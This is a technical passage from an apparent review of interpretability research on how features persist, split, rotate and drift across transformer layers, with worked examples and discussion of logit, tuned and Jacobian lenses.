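The following example has a stream of two dimensions and a text of five tokens. One block changes the stream as follows:

| Tokens | Stream before | Block's write | Stream after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | $(1, 0)$ | $(-1, 1)$ | $(0, 1)$ |
| 4, 5 | $(0, 0)$ | $(1, 0)$ | $(1, 0)$ |

Before the block, the only feature lies along $(1, 0)$ and is active on tokens 1 to 3. Matching by direction pairs it with the feature along $(1, 0)$ after the block, since their cosine is 1. But that later feature is active on tokens 4 and 5, so its Jaccard similarity with the original is 0 and its correlation is $-1$. Matching by activity instead pairs the original with the feature along $(0, 1)$, which has a Jaccard similarity and a correlation of 1 but a cosine of 0.

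A dictionary with one direction per latent would use the same latent for $(1, 0)$ before and after the block, even though completely different inputs activate it after the block. A crosscoder could use one latent for tokens 1 to 3 and give it the direction $(1, 0)$ before the block and $(0, 1)$ after it. If features are matched by origin, the original feature does not continue past the block, because the block wrote both of the later vectors.

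The effect criterion's verdict depends on how the block computes its write, which the table doesn't show. The block may read $(1, 0)$ and convert it to $(0, 1)$. Removing $(1, 0)$ before the block then has the same consequences as removing $(0, 1)$ after it, so the two count as the same feature. Alternatively, the block may get its information from another token through attention. It then writes $(-1, 1)$ even if the stream is empty, so removing $(1, 0)$ doesn't prevent $(0, 1)$ from appearing. In that case, the model computes the two features separately, even though they are perfectly correlated.

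To check how often correlated latents are causally linked, Balcells and colleagues set single latents to zero and measured the change in latents at the next layer. They kept the part of the activation that the SAE does not reconstruct, so that the SAE's errors would not distort the result. More strongly correlated pairs showed larger effects on average, but the relationship was weak. The test misses a dependence if a second latent supplies the same information, because the later latent then stays active.

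### Amplified, split and rebuilt features

Suppose a block turns $(1, 0)$ into $(2, 0)$ on the same tokens. Direction and activity are unchanged, but only half of the later vector has the old origin. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, describe neurons that could do this. In many recent models, a neuron multiplies two readings of the stream, and its write is roughly

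$$g\,(w_{\mathrm{in}} \cdot x)\, w_{\mathrm{out}}$$

where $g$ is a gate that depends on a further set of input weights. If $w_{\mathrm{in}}$ and $w_{\mathrm{out}}$ are both $(1, 0)$ and the gate is 0.5, a feature of strength 2 grows to 3. Gerstner and Schütze call such neurons enrichment neurons. If $w_{\mathrm{out}}$ is $(-1, 0)$ instead, the feature shrinks to 1, and they speak of a depletion neuron.

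Amplification makes it hard to say where a feature begins. Lindsey and colleagues found many crosscoder latents whose strength grows gradually over the layers. Several layers might compute such a feature jointly, or one layer might produce it and later layers amplify it. The strengths alone don't distinguish these two cases.

Splitting is harder to classify. For example, a feature along $(1, 0)$ might be active on tokens 1 to 4, while the next layer has one feature along $(0.8, 0.6)$ for tokens 1 and 2 and another along $(0.8, -0.6)$ for tokens 3 and 4. Each narrow feature has a cosine of 0.8 with the broad one, but only 0.28 with the other narrow one. For each narrow feature, necessity is 1 and sufficiency is 0.5, which would indicate a split. If all three features are rare in a long text, each narrow feature's correlation with the broad one is about 0.71. Balcells and colleagues require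 0.95, a threshold they chose by judging whether the descriptions of paired latents meant the same, so their rule would count this split as one feature disappearing and two new ones appearing. In GPT-2 small they found, for example, a latent for the word "evidence" in law, economics and science, and two layers later a latent for evidence in court.

A feature can also become narrower without changing direction. One latent that Yun and colleagues studied is active at layer 0 on the word "left" in all its senses. By layer 4 it is active mainly where "left" is a verb, and using its activation alone to identify the verb gave a precision of 97.2% and a recall of 95.8%. This is the same feature at both layers if features are matched by direction, but not if they are matched by the inputs on which they are active.

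Finally, suppose that $(1, 0)$ is present at layers 1 and 3 but not at layer 2. Comparing layers 1 and 3 directly shows the same direction and the same activity, but comparing only neighbouring layers shows one feature ending and another beginning. Judging by origin also gives two features. Henry (2026) may have found such cases in *The Concept Allocation Zone*. He measured how well the stream at each layer of 35 models separates two contrasting sets of texts, for concepts such as sentiment and negation. The separation often had more than one peak. A dip between peaks could mean that a block erased something, but other writes can also make a concept harder to distinguish.

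Interventions provide more direct evidence that later layers can restore what an earlier layer has lost. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) rotated the contents of a narrow subspace at one layer by slightly more than 100 degrees. In dense models, which use all their weights on every token, the angle returned to within about a degree of its normal value by the second-to-last layer. The paper attributes this kind of recovery to repair by later layers.

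### Chains of similar features

If a method compares only neighbouring layers, one has to follow a feature through the model link by link. But similarity does not carry over from link to link. A cosine of 0.9 corresponds to an angle of about 26 degrees, and if each layer turns the direction by that much in the same plane, four turns add up to 103 degrees. In general, the cosine $c$ of each link guarantees only that, after $n$ links,

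$$\cos(v_0, v_n) \ge \cos(n \arccos c)$$

as long as the total angle stays below 180 degrees. With $c = 0.9$, the guaranteed value is 0.62 after two links, 0.22 after three and $-0.23$ after four. This is the worst case. If every turn goes into a new dimension, the cosines multiply, and four links still leave a cosine of 0.66. To rule out a right angle between the first and last layers of a 26-layer model, however, every link would need a cosine of more than 0.998.

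Matching features by their activations has the same problem. A correlation is also a cosine, between two lists of activations after subtracting the average of each. A chain of five links, each with a correlation of 0.95, can therefore connect two uncorrelated features. Balcells and colleagues followed a latent for panic and anxiety from layer 0 to layer 5 of GPT-2 small, with correlations of 0.97, 0.99, 0.99, 0.99 and 0.98. Even with these values, the correlation between the two ends could be as low as about 0.64, although the descriptions at both ends mention panic.

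In real models, directions change enough between layers to matter when deciding whether two features are the same. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) compared directions for steering a model with their versions at other layers. In all four models, the typical cosine was about 0.5 between versions two layers apart and close to chance between versions eight layers apart. The direction for a risk-taking persona was an exception, keeping a cosine of 0.4 to 0.5 across 14 to 16 layers.

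If the residual connection carries a vector unchanged from layer 1 to layer 2 and from layer 2 to layer 3, the vector is the same in layers 1 and 3. If near matches also count, small differences between successive layers can add up until layers 1 and 3 no longer match. Comparing every layer directly with one reference layer avoids this problem, but the result may depend on which layer is chosen.

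### The argument for persistence

The usual reason to expect that features persist is an argument with three premises:

1. The residual connection copies the stream unchanged from layer to layer.
2. Later blocks seldom overwrite what is already there.
3. Later blocks read the same direction that the earlier block wrote.

If all three hold, a feature that one block writes will stay in place and keep its function. Elhage and colleagues claimed only that information persists unless a layer actively deletes it. Yun and colleagues went further and concluded that a strong early feature is carried to the end with gradually decreasing weight. They inferred this from the activity of their latents, which changes smoothly with depth. This is weak evidence, because each latent has one fixed direction. If a feature kept its full strength but slowly rotated to another direction, the activity of its original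 latent would also decline smoothly.

Residual connections copy each addition to the stream forward to later layers, but *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* points out that this doesn't determine how later blocks respond. It does suggest that residual connections may make it easier for training to find functions in which additions to the stream keep their effect. If so, additions tend to keep their effect in trained models, but the architecture doesn't guarantee it.

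It is doubtful that blocks seldom overwrite the stream, at least in later layers. Janiak and colleagues traced the erasure of only one head's output, but the weights that Gerstner and Schütze examined suggest that erasure is more general. In all 12 of their models, the median cosine between a neuron's input and output weights is positive in the early layers and negative at the end, so late neurons tend towards depletion. However, weights show what a neuron can remove, not how much it removes on real text.

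Balcells and colleagues found that more than half of the latents at each layer of GPT-2 small appear or disappear there, rising to about 80% in the later layers. A feature might seem to disappear because the next SAE fails to represent it, so they searched for the missing features in that SAE's reconstruction error and found no sign of them. Some of these features may have split or merged, which would count as disappearing under the high threshold.

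Similar activations at neighbouring layers are weak evidence against overwriting. For example, the vectors $(10, 1, 0)$ and $(10, 0, 1)$ have a cosine similarity of 0.99, even though a small feature has moved to a perpendicular direction. *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* reports such similarity as a reason to expect latents that are active at many layers. The researchers subtracted the average activation at each layer before comparing, which removes what all tokens share, but a large component that varies between tokens can still hide this kind of change.

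Some evidence suggests that latents with similar directions in neighbouring layers also have similar meanings. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) paired latents by direction and compared their automatically generated descriptions. The average semantic similarity was 0.682 for the pairs with the most persistent directions and 0.157 for those with the least persistent. Most of the persistent pairs were latents for single tokens, such as the names "Cruz" and "Matt", so the result may not extend to more abstract features.

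Over longer distances, later blocks may need to read a different direction. Lindsey and colleagues found that the directions of most crosscoder latents drift substantially across layers, and suspect that MLPs pass on many features in a new direction. *ScopeSAE* (2026) selects a layer for each token, and 87 of 100 latents drew on a single layer for all the tokens that activated them most. Henry's companion paper, *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026), compares a concept's direction at the start and end of the region where it forms, and in 15.4% of cases the two were nearly perpendicular. Part of that difference may be noise, since the direction is harder to estimate before the concept has formed.

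## How far feature directions change with depth

Comparing a direction at layer 5 with one at layer 20 requires both layers to use the same coordinates. Within a single model, the residual connection gives all layers the same axes. Two separately trained models generally don't share axes, so the third axis of one is unrelated to the third axis of the other.

### One coordinate system for all layers

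Let $R$ be a rotation, a matrix that changes directions but preserves all lengths and angles. Suppose we rotate the embeddings and everything that blocks write to the stream, and let every matrix that reads from the stream undo the rotation first:

$$x^0 \to R\,x^0, \qquad W_{\mathrm{out}} \to R\,W_{\mathrm{out}}, \qquad W_{\mathrm{in}} \to W_{\mathrm{in}}R^\top, \qquad U \to U R^\top$$

The stream is now $Rx^l$ at every layer, and each block receives $W_{\mathrm{in}}R^\top R\,x^l = W_{\mathrm{in}}x^l$, as before, so the model's outputs don't change. Elhage and colleagues made this argument in 2021 to show that the stream's axes have no built-in meaning.

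The normalisation layers need some changes before the rotation. Dividing by the length causes no problem, because $R$ preserves lengths. The learned scale $\gamma$ acts on each coordinate separately and would conflict with a rotation, but one can multiply it into the matrix that reads next. One can also move LayerNorm's subtraction of the mean into the matrices that write to the stream.

Rotating each layer differently changes what the model computes. Suppose the stream is $(2, 0)$ and a block writes $(0, 1)$, so the next layer receives $(2, 1)$. Rotating the whole model by a quarter turn changes these vectors to $(0, 2)$, $(-1, 0)$ and $(-1, 2)$, and the first two still add up to the third. If we rotate only the weights of the later layers, they need $(-1, 2)$ as input to produce the same result, but the residual connection still delivers $(2, 1)$. The block would have to write an extra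 $(-3, 1)$ to correct this, and a different correction for every other vector. In a network without residual connections, changing the next layer's weights would be enough to compensate for the rotation.

A block can move a feature to another direction by adding the right vector, even though the layers share the same coordinates. How much this happens in trained models has to be measured.

Oskin (2026), in *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, shows that the coordinates of two separately trained models have little in common. He trained several copies of a 12-layer, 125-million-parameter model that differed only in their random seeds, then rotated one copy to align its unembedding with another's. The unembeddings then agreed fairly well, with an $R^2$ of 0.81, but the directions for concepts at the same layer were still 89.7 degrees apart on average, about as far as random ones. If the copies had differed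 only by a common rotation, aligning the unembeddings would have aligned the concepts too. Training therefore produced models that work equally well but arrange their concepts differently.

### Privileged bases

A basis is privileged if something about the network singles out its axes, so that what the network represents tends to line up with them. The neurons of an MLP form such a basis. The rotation argument suggests that the axes of the residual stream don't, but trained models often have outlier dimensions, a few coordinates with far larger values than the rest. These outliers are evidence of a privileged basis because they are only visible along particular axes. For example, the vector $(8, 0, 0, 0)$ has an outlier, but a rotation can turn it into $(4, 4, 4, 4)$, which has none.

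Elhage, Lasenby and Olah investigated the cause in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (2023). They ruled out layer normalisation and rounding errors, and tentatively attributed it to Adam, the usual training algorithm. Adam adjusts the step size for each weight separately, so the result of training depends on the axes even though the function the model can compute does not.

Outlier dimensions are also large enough to hide changes in smaller features when one compares whole activations between layers.

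### Drift of labelled concepts

To avoid this problem, one can follow the direction of a single concept. *Geometric Evolution Maps* does so for 17 concepts, including sentiment, negation and deception, in 29 models with up to 14 billion parameters. (These are the figures of the August 2026 revision. The original version of May 2026 covered fewer models.) For each concept, the study uses about 250 pairs of sentences, of which one expresses the concept and the other doesn't. The concept's direction at layer $l$ is the difference between the average activations of the two groups at the last token, scaled to length 1:

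$$u^{(l)} = \frac{\bar{h}_+^{(l)} - \bar{h}_-^{(l)}}{\|\bar{h}_+^{(l)} - \bar{h}_-^{(l)}\|}$$

The study also measures how well each layer separates the groups, by dividing the distance between their averages by the spread within them. This separation rises and falls with depth. Each region in which a concept forms runs from one low point to the next, and a concept has an average of 2.21 such regions per model. Henry stresses in the companion paper that a region is only a location and that several concepts may share one.

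The mean cosine between feature directions in the first and last layers of a region is 0.285, and the cosine is below 0.5 for 91.5% of the 493 combinations of model and concept. The mean is 0.489 in Qwen2.5-3B, the model with the least drift, and 0.103 in GPT-2 small. All cosines are absolute values, so a complete reversal of direction would count as no change.

For comparison, the study estimated each direction twice from separate halves of the sentence pairs. At the layer with the best separation, the two estimates had a mean cosine of 0.970 in seven models. If a concept's direction didn't change between layers, its cosine across those layers should be close to this value.

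The value of 0.285 depends on how one divides the layers into regions. A direction can turn further over a longer region, and the correlation between a region's cosine and its length is $-0.53$. A method that found shorter regions would measure less drift in the same models. Counting every region equally, instead of first averaging within each combination of model and concept, raises the mean to 0.342.

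The change per layer is easier to compare. Within a region, a feature's directions in neighbouring layers have a mean cosine of about 0.7, or an angle of about 45 degrees. If each turn goes into a new dimension, the cosine falls to about 0.5 after two layers and 0.06 after eight. This closely matches how most directions drift in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, although that study used other models and mostly other concepts. Directions turn more per layer in models with fewer layers. The mean cosine is about 0.41 in GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers, and 0.88 in Gemma 2 9B, which has many more.

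According to *Geometric Evolution Maps*, the direction settles once the region ends, but the evidence is mixed. The mean cosine between a region's last layer and the layer after it is 0.906, but in 45.2% of cases the region ends at the model's final layer, which the study compares with itself, giving a cosine of 1. In the remaining cases the mean is 0.828, a turn of 34 degrees, so the direction is still turning, though more slowly than before. The study also didn't compare the direction at the region's end with the direction at the final layer, so we don't know how much of it remains at the output.

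By this measure, the directions carry the concepts. In the 472 combinations where removing a concept's direction from the stream just after a region reduced the separation at the final layer, the average reduction was 66.3%. Removing a random direction reduced the separation by 0.07%.

### Concepts that turn together

Feature directions can change with depth while the angles between them stay the same. If $f = (1, 0)$ and $g = (0.6, 0.8)$ both rotate by 90 degrees, they become $(0, 1)$ and $(-0.8, 0.6)$. Each now has a cosine of 0 with its original direction, but the cosine between the two is still 0.6.

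The risk-taking directions behave somewhat like this. The study built them by nine methods, and directions from related methods resemble each other at every depth and in all four models. The kinds of method being compared explain 60% of the variation in the cosines, while depth explains only 4.5%. Henry also cites 2026 work by Sofroniew and colleagues, which found that the arrangement of 171 emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5 is stable across depth, particularly from the early-middle layers to the late ones.

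Oskin tested directly whether concept directions rotate together from one layer to the next. He fitted a single rotation from about 250,000 residual-stream vectors at one layer to those at the next, without using the concept directions. This rotation predicted the next layer's concept directions with an $R^2$ of 0.93, compared with 0.76 for assuming that the directions did not change. The average turn was 29 degrees per layer, and the same rotation worked almost equally well on other texts.

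Oskin traces the turn to the way a layer responds to its input. Suppose the best linear approximation to what a layer writes is $Ah$, where $h$ is the stream it receives. The next layer then receives roughly $(I + A)h$. We can split $A$ into two parts:

$$A = \tfrac{1}{2}(A + A^\top) + \tfrac{1}{2}(A - A^\top)$$

The first part is symmetric and stretches or shrinks the space along perpendicular axes. The second is antisymmetric and always adds a vector perpendicular to its input. For example, an antisymmetric layer might turn $(1, 0)$ into $(1, 0.55)$ and $(0, 1)$ into $(-0.55, 1)$. Both vectors turn by 29 degrees and stay perpendicular to each other.

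A layer avoids a common turn only if $A$ is symmetric. Nothing in a transformer makes it symmetric, because the layer uses separate weights to read from the stream and write to it. In Oskin's models, the antisymmetric part had a share of 0.675 to 0.687, close to the 0.706 of a random matrix. If this explanation is right, feature directions should drift by default unless something specific keeps them in place. But the evidence comes from five training runs of one small architecture.

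### Directions that feed the output

Only the unembedding reads the final stream in fixed directions. In Oskin's models, blocks in most of the network write nearly at right angles to the directions that matter for the prediction. Oskin passed each write through the unembedding and measured the angle between the result and the model's final logits. The angle was between 75 and 96 degrees at every layer for attention, while for MLPs it was close to 85 degrees in the middle of the network and fell to about 55 at the end.

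Oskin's explanation is that attention averages vectors from different tokens. If these vectors contained predictions of the next word, averaging would mix up the predictions for different positions. To test this, he rotated the vectors that attention copies by 10 degrees towards the unembedding's directions. The model's loss rose 64 times as much as after a random rotation of the same size. When each position kept its own rotated vector, without averaging, the two rotations did almost equal damage. This supports the explanation for attention, but the explanation doesn't cover MLPs, which don't mix tokens. Oskin suggests that MLPs write in the same part of the space because the content they work on is already there.

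The model mostly writes the final answer into the residual stream as new content, rather than rotating existing content into place. Between layers 8 and 11, the best single rotation accounted for only 38% of the change in the stream, and 64% of the resulting vector was new content perpendicular to the rotated old vector. A rotation can still fit the concept directions well, because that fit describes how a set of concepts moves over one layer and leaves out most of what else the stream contains.

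Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, followed the directions from which the next word can be read. For eight Qwen2.5 and OLMo 2 models, they trained a separate map at each layer that corrects the stream before it goes into the unembedding:

$$\tilde{h}_l = (I + A_l)h_l + b_l$$

Here $A_l$ is a learned correction, unlike the $A$ in Oskin's account. The analysis takes the directions on which each $A_l$ acts most strongly, mainly the top 5 to 15%, and compares the subspaces they span at neighbouring layers. The similarity rises over the first 20% of the layers, stays nearly level for the next 59%, and falls over the last 21%. Deeper models mostly have a longer middle phase.

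During the middle phase, the corrected stream's top candidate comes to match the model's final prediction in about 56% of cases, compared with 3 to 10% without the correction. The prediction is already present, but in directions that the unembedding does not use. In the last phase, MLP writes become much larger and align the prediction with the unembedding.

Features can change direction even when the subspace containing them is stable. A quarter turn within a plane moves every vector in it but not the plane itself, so individual concepts can drift during the level middle phase. Lombardo and colleagues also found that the vector each layer adds is nearly perpendicular to the stream. This fits Oskin's account, but two unrelated vectors in thousands of dimensions would be nearly perpendicular too. The researchers based the phases on correlations and didn't test them by intervening.

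### Training with a rotation in the middle

Oskin also trained models with a fixed rotation inserted into the stream halfway through the network. By the argument about common rotations, later layers could normally cancel this by rotating all their weights and the unembedding. They couldn't do so completely here because his models use the same matrix to embed tokens at the start and to score them at the end.

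During training, a penalty pushed the first six layers to keep their content perpendicular to the final prediction, and the last six to align with it. With the penalty alone, six of eight runs broke down, and only one of the other two came close to normal quality. With the rotation added, seven of eight runs succeeded. All nine runs succeeded with a simpler rotation that only swaps neighbouring coordinates and flips some signs. Normalisation scales can largely absorb such a swap, but not a rotation that mixes all coordinates. In 25 successful runs with 13 different rotations, the models performed about as well as successful models trained normally.

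The layers can therefore learn to work with a sudden change of coordinates if it is present during training. When Oskin applied the rotation to a model that he had trained without it, the final vector pointed 83 degrees away from where it should have been. Even with the inserted rotation, concept directions in the first half drifted almost as fast as in ordinary models, turning by 28.7 degrees per layer compared with 29.0.

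Oskin suggests that the rotation makes training more reliable because the model doesn't have to search for suitable directions. This claim is harder to judge because his training recipe left out common stabilising techniques, and only five of nine ordinary runs succeeded with it.

### Other explanations for the drift

The difference vector between two groups of sentences can change direction from layer to layer even if no feature does. Suppose the groups differ in vocabulary, represented along $(1, 0)$, and in meaning, represented along $(0, 1)$. If the difference is $(3, 1)$ at an early layer and $(1, 3)$ at a later one, the cosine between these two vectors is 0.6, although neither feature's direction has changed. Something like this must happen in the first layers, because the vector at the last token initially represents only that token, not the rest of the sentence.

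Differences of this kind contain several things. The risk-taking study built some of its directions from instructions to take or avoid risks in a particular task. Removing components related to wording, quantities and answer format left only 32% of these directions' effect on the model's behaviour in the task. The direction for a risk-taking persona, which drifted least, came from averaging over the model's own responses instead of reading a single position. Averaging may remove some of the content that changes with depth, though the study didn't test this.

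Human raters judged that for three of the 17 concepts in *Geometric Evolution Maps*, many of the supposedly neutral sentences in the sentence pairs expressed the opposite of the concept. The direction for moral valence, for instance, runs from bad to good and doesn't indicate whether a text has moral content.

Changing mixtures explain Oskin's result less convincingly. If each concept's mixture changed in its own way, a rotation fitted without any of the concepts should not predict how all their directions change.

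Estimation error could also lower the cosines. If the errors at two layers are independent, then approximately

$$\cos_{\mathrm{observed}} = \cos_{\mathrm{true}}\,\sqrt{\rho_1\rho_2}$$

where $\rho_1$ and $\rho_2$ are the cosines between independent estimates at each layer. To get 0.285 without any real turn, with $\rho_2 = 0.97$ at the end of the region, $\rho_1$ would have to be about 0.08. The estimates at the start would then be almost pure noise. That is conceivable at the very first layers, where the concept has barely formed, and *Geometric Evolution Maps* measured the ceiling only where separation is best. It is less plausible for regions that start further up. Gemma 2 2B is a special case, because even its best layer has a ceiling of only 0.760, so 250 pairs are too few to measure its drift well.

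Changes in the stream's mean and length explain little of the change in feature directions. If a layer adds the same vector to every activation, the vector cancels when one group's average is subtracted from the other's. Multiplying all activations by a constant doesn't change any cosine. The stream's growth matters indirectly, because later writes tend to be longer and can outweigh an earlier one.

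Blocks may pass a feature on in a new direction. If a block reads $(1, 0)$ and writes $(0, 1)$, the stream becomes $(1, 1)$, and the measured direction turns by 45 degrees. If it writes $(0, 5)$, the turn is 79 degrees. In both cases the original feature remains at full strength, so a later block can still read it. A low cosine therefore doesn't show that the old direction has become useless. Showing that would require testing how well the old direction still separates the sentences at the later layer.

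There is some evidence for such relays. In Pythia-6.9B, GPT-2 XL and Qwen2.5-7B, *Geometric Evolution Maps* removed a concept's directions just after its earlier regions and measured the separation after the last one. It fell in 37 of 42 cases, by an average of 15 to 40% depending on the model, so later representations depend partly on earlier ones. The remaining separation may come from other routes, or from parts of the concept that removing a single direction misses.

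### Skipping and swapping layers

In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024), Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark deleted single layers or swapped two neighbouring ones, without retraining, and the models kept 72 to 95% of their original prediction accuracy. If neighbouring layers read and wrote in very different directions, these changes should have made the models fail. The models were much more sensitive to changes in the first layers than in the middle ones.

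This robustness is compatible with substantial drift in feature directions. When two neighbouring layers are swapped, each receives a stream that is only one layer too early or too late. A feature that turns by 29 degrees still has 87% of its strength along its old direction, and one that turns by 45 degrees still has 71%. A deleted layer may also have contributed little to the next word, or later layers may have compensated for its absence. The experiments limit how much neighbouring layers can differ, but they provide little evidence about whether a feature keeps its direction over ten or twenty layers.

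*Transformer Layers as Painters* (Sun, Pickett and colleagues, 2024) tested models with several middle layers skipped, reordered or run in parallel. Performance declined gradually, and reordering hurt mathematics and reasoning more than other tasks. Replacing the middle layers with copies of a single one did far more damage. Middle layers can therefore use each other's outputs, but they don't all do the same job.

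Removing a concept also works similarly well at neighbouring layers, as long as one uses the direction measured at each layer. In *Geometric Evolution Maps*, removal just after a region worked better than removal at the layer with the best separation in 69.2% of cases, mostly because later removal leaves fewer layers in which the concept can recover. Compared with the same number of layers at similar depths, the layers just after a region worked better only 53.3% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. They worked better than layers drawn at random from the whole network in 76.5% of comparisons in 13 models, but in GPT-2 small and two of the Qwen models the random layers usually worked better.

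## Linear maps from one layer to another

If a concept lies along one direction at a middle layer and along another at the output, a researcher can try to undo the change with a matrix. The simplest version uses one matrix per layer for all inputs. Most work aims to translate the residual stream into words. A lens does this by turning the vector at an intermediate layer into a score for every token in the vocabulary, which gives a ranked list of tokens for each layer and position. Other work predicts one layer's vector from another's without scoring tokens.

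### Three lenses

The oldest lens applies no correction at all. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in 2020. It applies the model's final normalisation and its unembedding matrix $U$ directly to the stream $h_l$ of an earlier layer:

$$\mathrm{softmax}\big(U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_l)\big)$$

The top token is the one the model would predict if it stopped after layer $l$. This reading is right only if layer $l$ already represents each token along the direction that $U$ uses for it. Feature directions drift between layers, so this is doubtful outside the last layers. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) summarises the known problems: logit-lens readings favour certain tokens, are unreliable in early layers, and fail entirely on some models, such as BLOOM and OPT.

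In 2023, Belrose and colleagues proposed the tuned lens, which first passes the stream through an affine map, meaning a matrix multiplication followed by the addition of a fixed vector:

$$\mathrm{softmax}\big(U\,\mathrm{norm}(A_l h_l + b_l)\big)$$

Every layer has its own $A_l$ and $b_l$, which training adjusts to bring the reading as close as possible to the model's final prediction. Lombardo and colleagues trained corrections of the same form for their eight models. Other researchers have used the tuned lens to prepare activations for a dictionary shared by all layers.

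The tuned lens can use anything in the stream that correlates with the final prediction, whether or not the later layers use it. Suppose two features are always equally active, so the stream is always $(a, a)$, and the later layers read only the first coordinate. A map that reads the second coordinate predicts the output just as well as one that reads the first.

The Jacobian lens measures effects instead of correlations. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) introduced it in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. A Jacobian is a matrix of derivatives. Here, the entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the rate at which coordinate $i$ of the final stream changes when one changes coordinate $j$ of the stream at layer $l$. In the example with two features, the column for the second coordinate would be $(0, 1)$: the residual connection copies a change in that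 coordinate to the final stream, but the later layers don't respond to it. A change at position $t$ can affect the final stream at that position and, through attention, at every later position $t'$. The lens averages over both positions and over 1,000 prompts that resemble training text:

$$J_l = \mathbb{E}_{t,\; t' \ge t,\; \mathrm{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\mathrm{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{l,\,t}}\right], \qquad \mathrm{softmax}\big(U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_l h_l)\big)$$

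Computing $J_l$ takes one forward pass and $d$ backward passes per prompt. After that, each reading needs only one extra matrix multiplication.

If $J_l$ is the identity matrix $I$, which leaves every vector unchanged, the formula becomes the logit lens. To see what the logit lens omits, write $F(h_l)$ for everything the later layers add at the same position. The final stream is $h_l + F(h_l)$, and its derivative is

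$$I + \frac{\partial F}{\partial h_l}$$

The first term is the copy that the residual connection carries forward. The second is the response of the later blocks, which the logit lens leaves out.

For example, suppose the output weights read "cat" along $(0, 1)$ and "dog" along $(1, 0)$, but a middle layer represents "cat" along $(1, 0)$ and "dog" along $(0, 1)$. The later layers convert one format into the other. Given the stream $(a, b)$, they write $(b - a,\; a - b)$, so the final stream is $(b, a)$ and the Jacobian is

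$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

When the middle layer represents "cat" with strength 2, its stream is $(2, 0)$. If we ignore normalisation, the logit lens gives "dog" a score of 2 and "cat" a score of 0. The Jacobian lens first computes $J\,(2, 0)^\top = (0, 2)^\top$, then gives "cat" a score of 2 and "dog" a score of 0. It also recovers the middle layer's direction for "cat", since the "cat" row of $UJ$ is $(0, 1)\,J = (1, 0)$. Gurnee's team calls the rows of $UJ$ J-lens vectors, and there is one for every token at every layer.

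In this example, the later layers do the same thing to every input, but in a real model their response depends on the context, so the average over contexts matters. Consider the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". To answer "8", the model must first identify the animal as a spider. On this prompt, strengthening a "spider" direction might mainly raise the score of "8", while on most other prompts it would raise the score of "spider" itself. If it raised "spider" by 1 in nine contexts out of ten and "8" by 1 in the tenth, the averages would be 0.9 and 0.1, and the lens would show "spider" even on the prompt about legs. This is the intended result, because the lens is meant to find concepts the model could put into words, however it is currently using them.

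The tuned lens has the opposite tendency. Training rewards it for giving "8" as early as possible, and Gurnee and colleagues report that on prompts with unspoken intermediate steps it tends to skip ahead to the answer. They found it less useful than even the logit lens for studying such steps. Finding the layer at which the answer becomes predictable requires a lens that skips ahead. But a tuned-lens reading of "8" at layer 20 doesn't show that the model has already computed the number, because the map itself may have made the step from "spider" to "8".

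### Readings at different depths

Gurnee and colleagues worked mainly with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and give depth as a percentage of the way through the network. Up to about 38%, the Jacobian lens mostly returns noise. From there to about 92%, it returns concepts that may appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. In the last few layers, it returns the next token instead and agrees closely with the logit lens. For example, the researchers told the model to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting. Halfway through the word "crookedly", the lens ranked "orange" first over a range of layers, then gave the rest of the word in the final layers.

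Intermediate results can appear in the order the model needs them. Claude Opus 4.5 received the prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =" and correctly answered 49. The lens showed none of the numbers 21, 42 and 49 in roughly the first third of the network. All three then rose in the ranking together and separated from a depth of about 71%. The number 21 reached the top first, 42 followed about eight percentage points later, and 49 reached it only in the final layers. Interventions on the activations confirmed that the model used each number at these depths.

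The team also compared J-lens vectors across layers by checking whether tokens with similar vectors at one layer also have similar vectors at another. The layers fell into three blocks: the first third, a long middle and a short end. The boundaries look sharper than they are because the comparison used only 25 layers, and in some models the change was more gradual. The measure ignores any rotation that all the vectors share, so the vectors could still rotate together from layer to layer within the middle block, as Oskin's concept directions did.

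The noise in the early layers has two possible causes. Those layers may contain little that the model could put into words, or one matrix may be a poor summary of so many later layers. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026) provide some support for the second explanation in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*. They found that the lens's error as a linear approximation in Qwen3-8B grows with distance from the output.

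An experiment that doesn't depend on the lens shows that the model begins to process the input differently at about the depth where the lens's readings become clear. Gurnee and colleagues replaced the embedding of a country's name with a mixture of two countries' embeddings, $(1-\alpha)\,e_B + \alpha\,e_A$, in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___". In the early layers, the activation moved smoothly from country B to country A as $\alpha$ rose. From a depth of about 38%, it stayed near country B until $\alpha$ reached a threshold, then jumped to country A. The earlier layers could still contain concepts that the lens misses.

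### Swapping and removing concepts

A concept that appears in a reading may have no influence on what the model does next. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues exchanged one concept for another. If $v_s$ and $v_t$ are the J-lens vectors of the two tokens, and $V$ is the matrix with these two columns, then

$$c = V^{+}h, \qquad h' = h + V\big(\sigma(c) - c\big)$$

The pseudoinverse $V^{+}$ gives the coefficients of the combination of $v_s$ and $v_t$ closest to $h$, and $\sigma$ swaps them. If $v_s = (1, 0, 0)$ and $v_t = (0, 1, 0)$, the activation $(3, 1, 5)$ becomes $(1, 3, 5)$. The component of $h$ orthogonal to both vectors stays the same.

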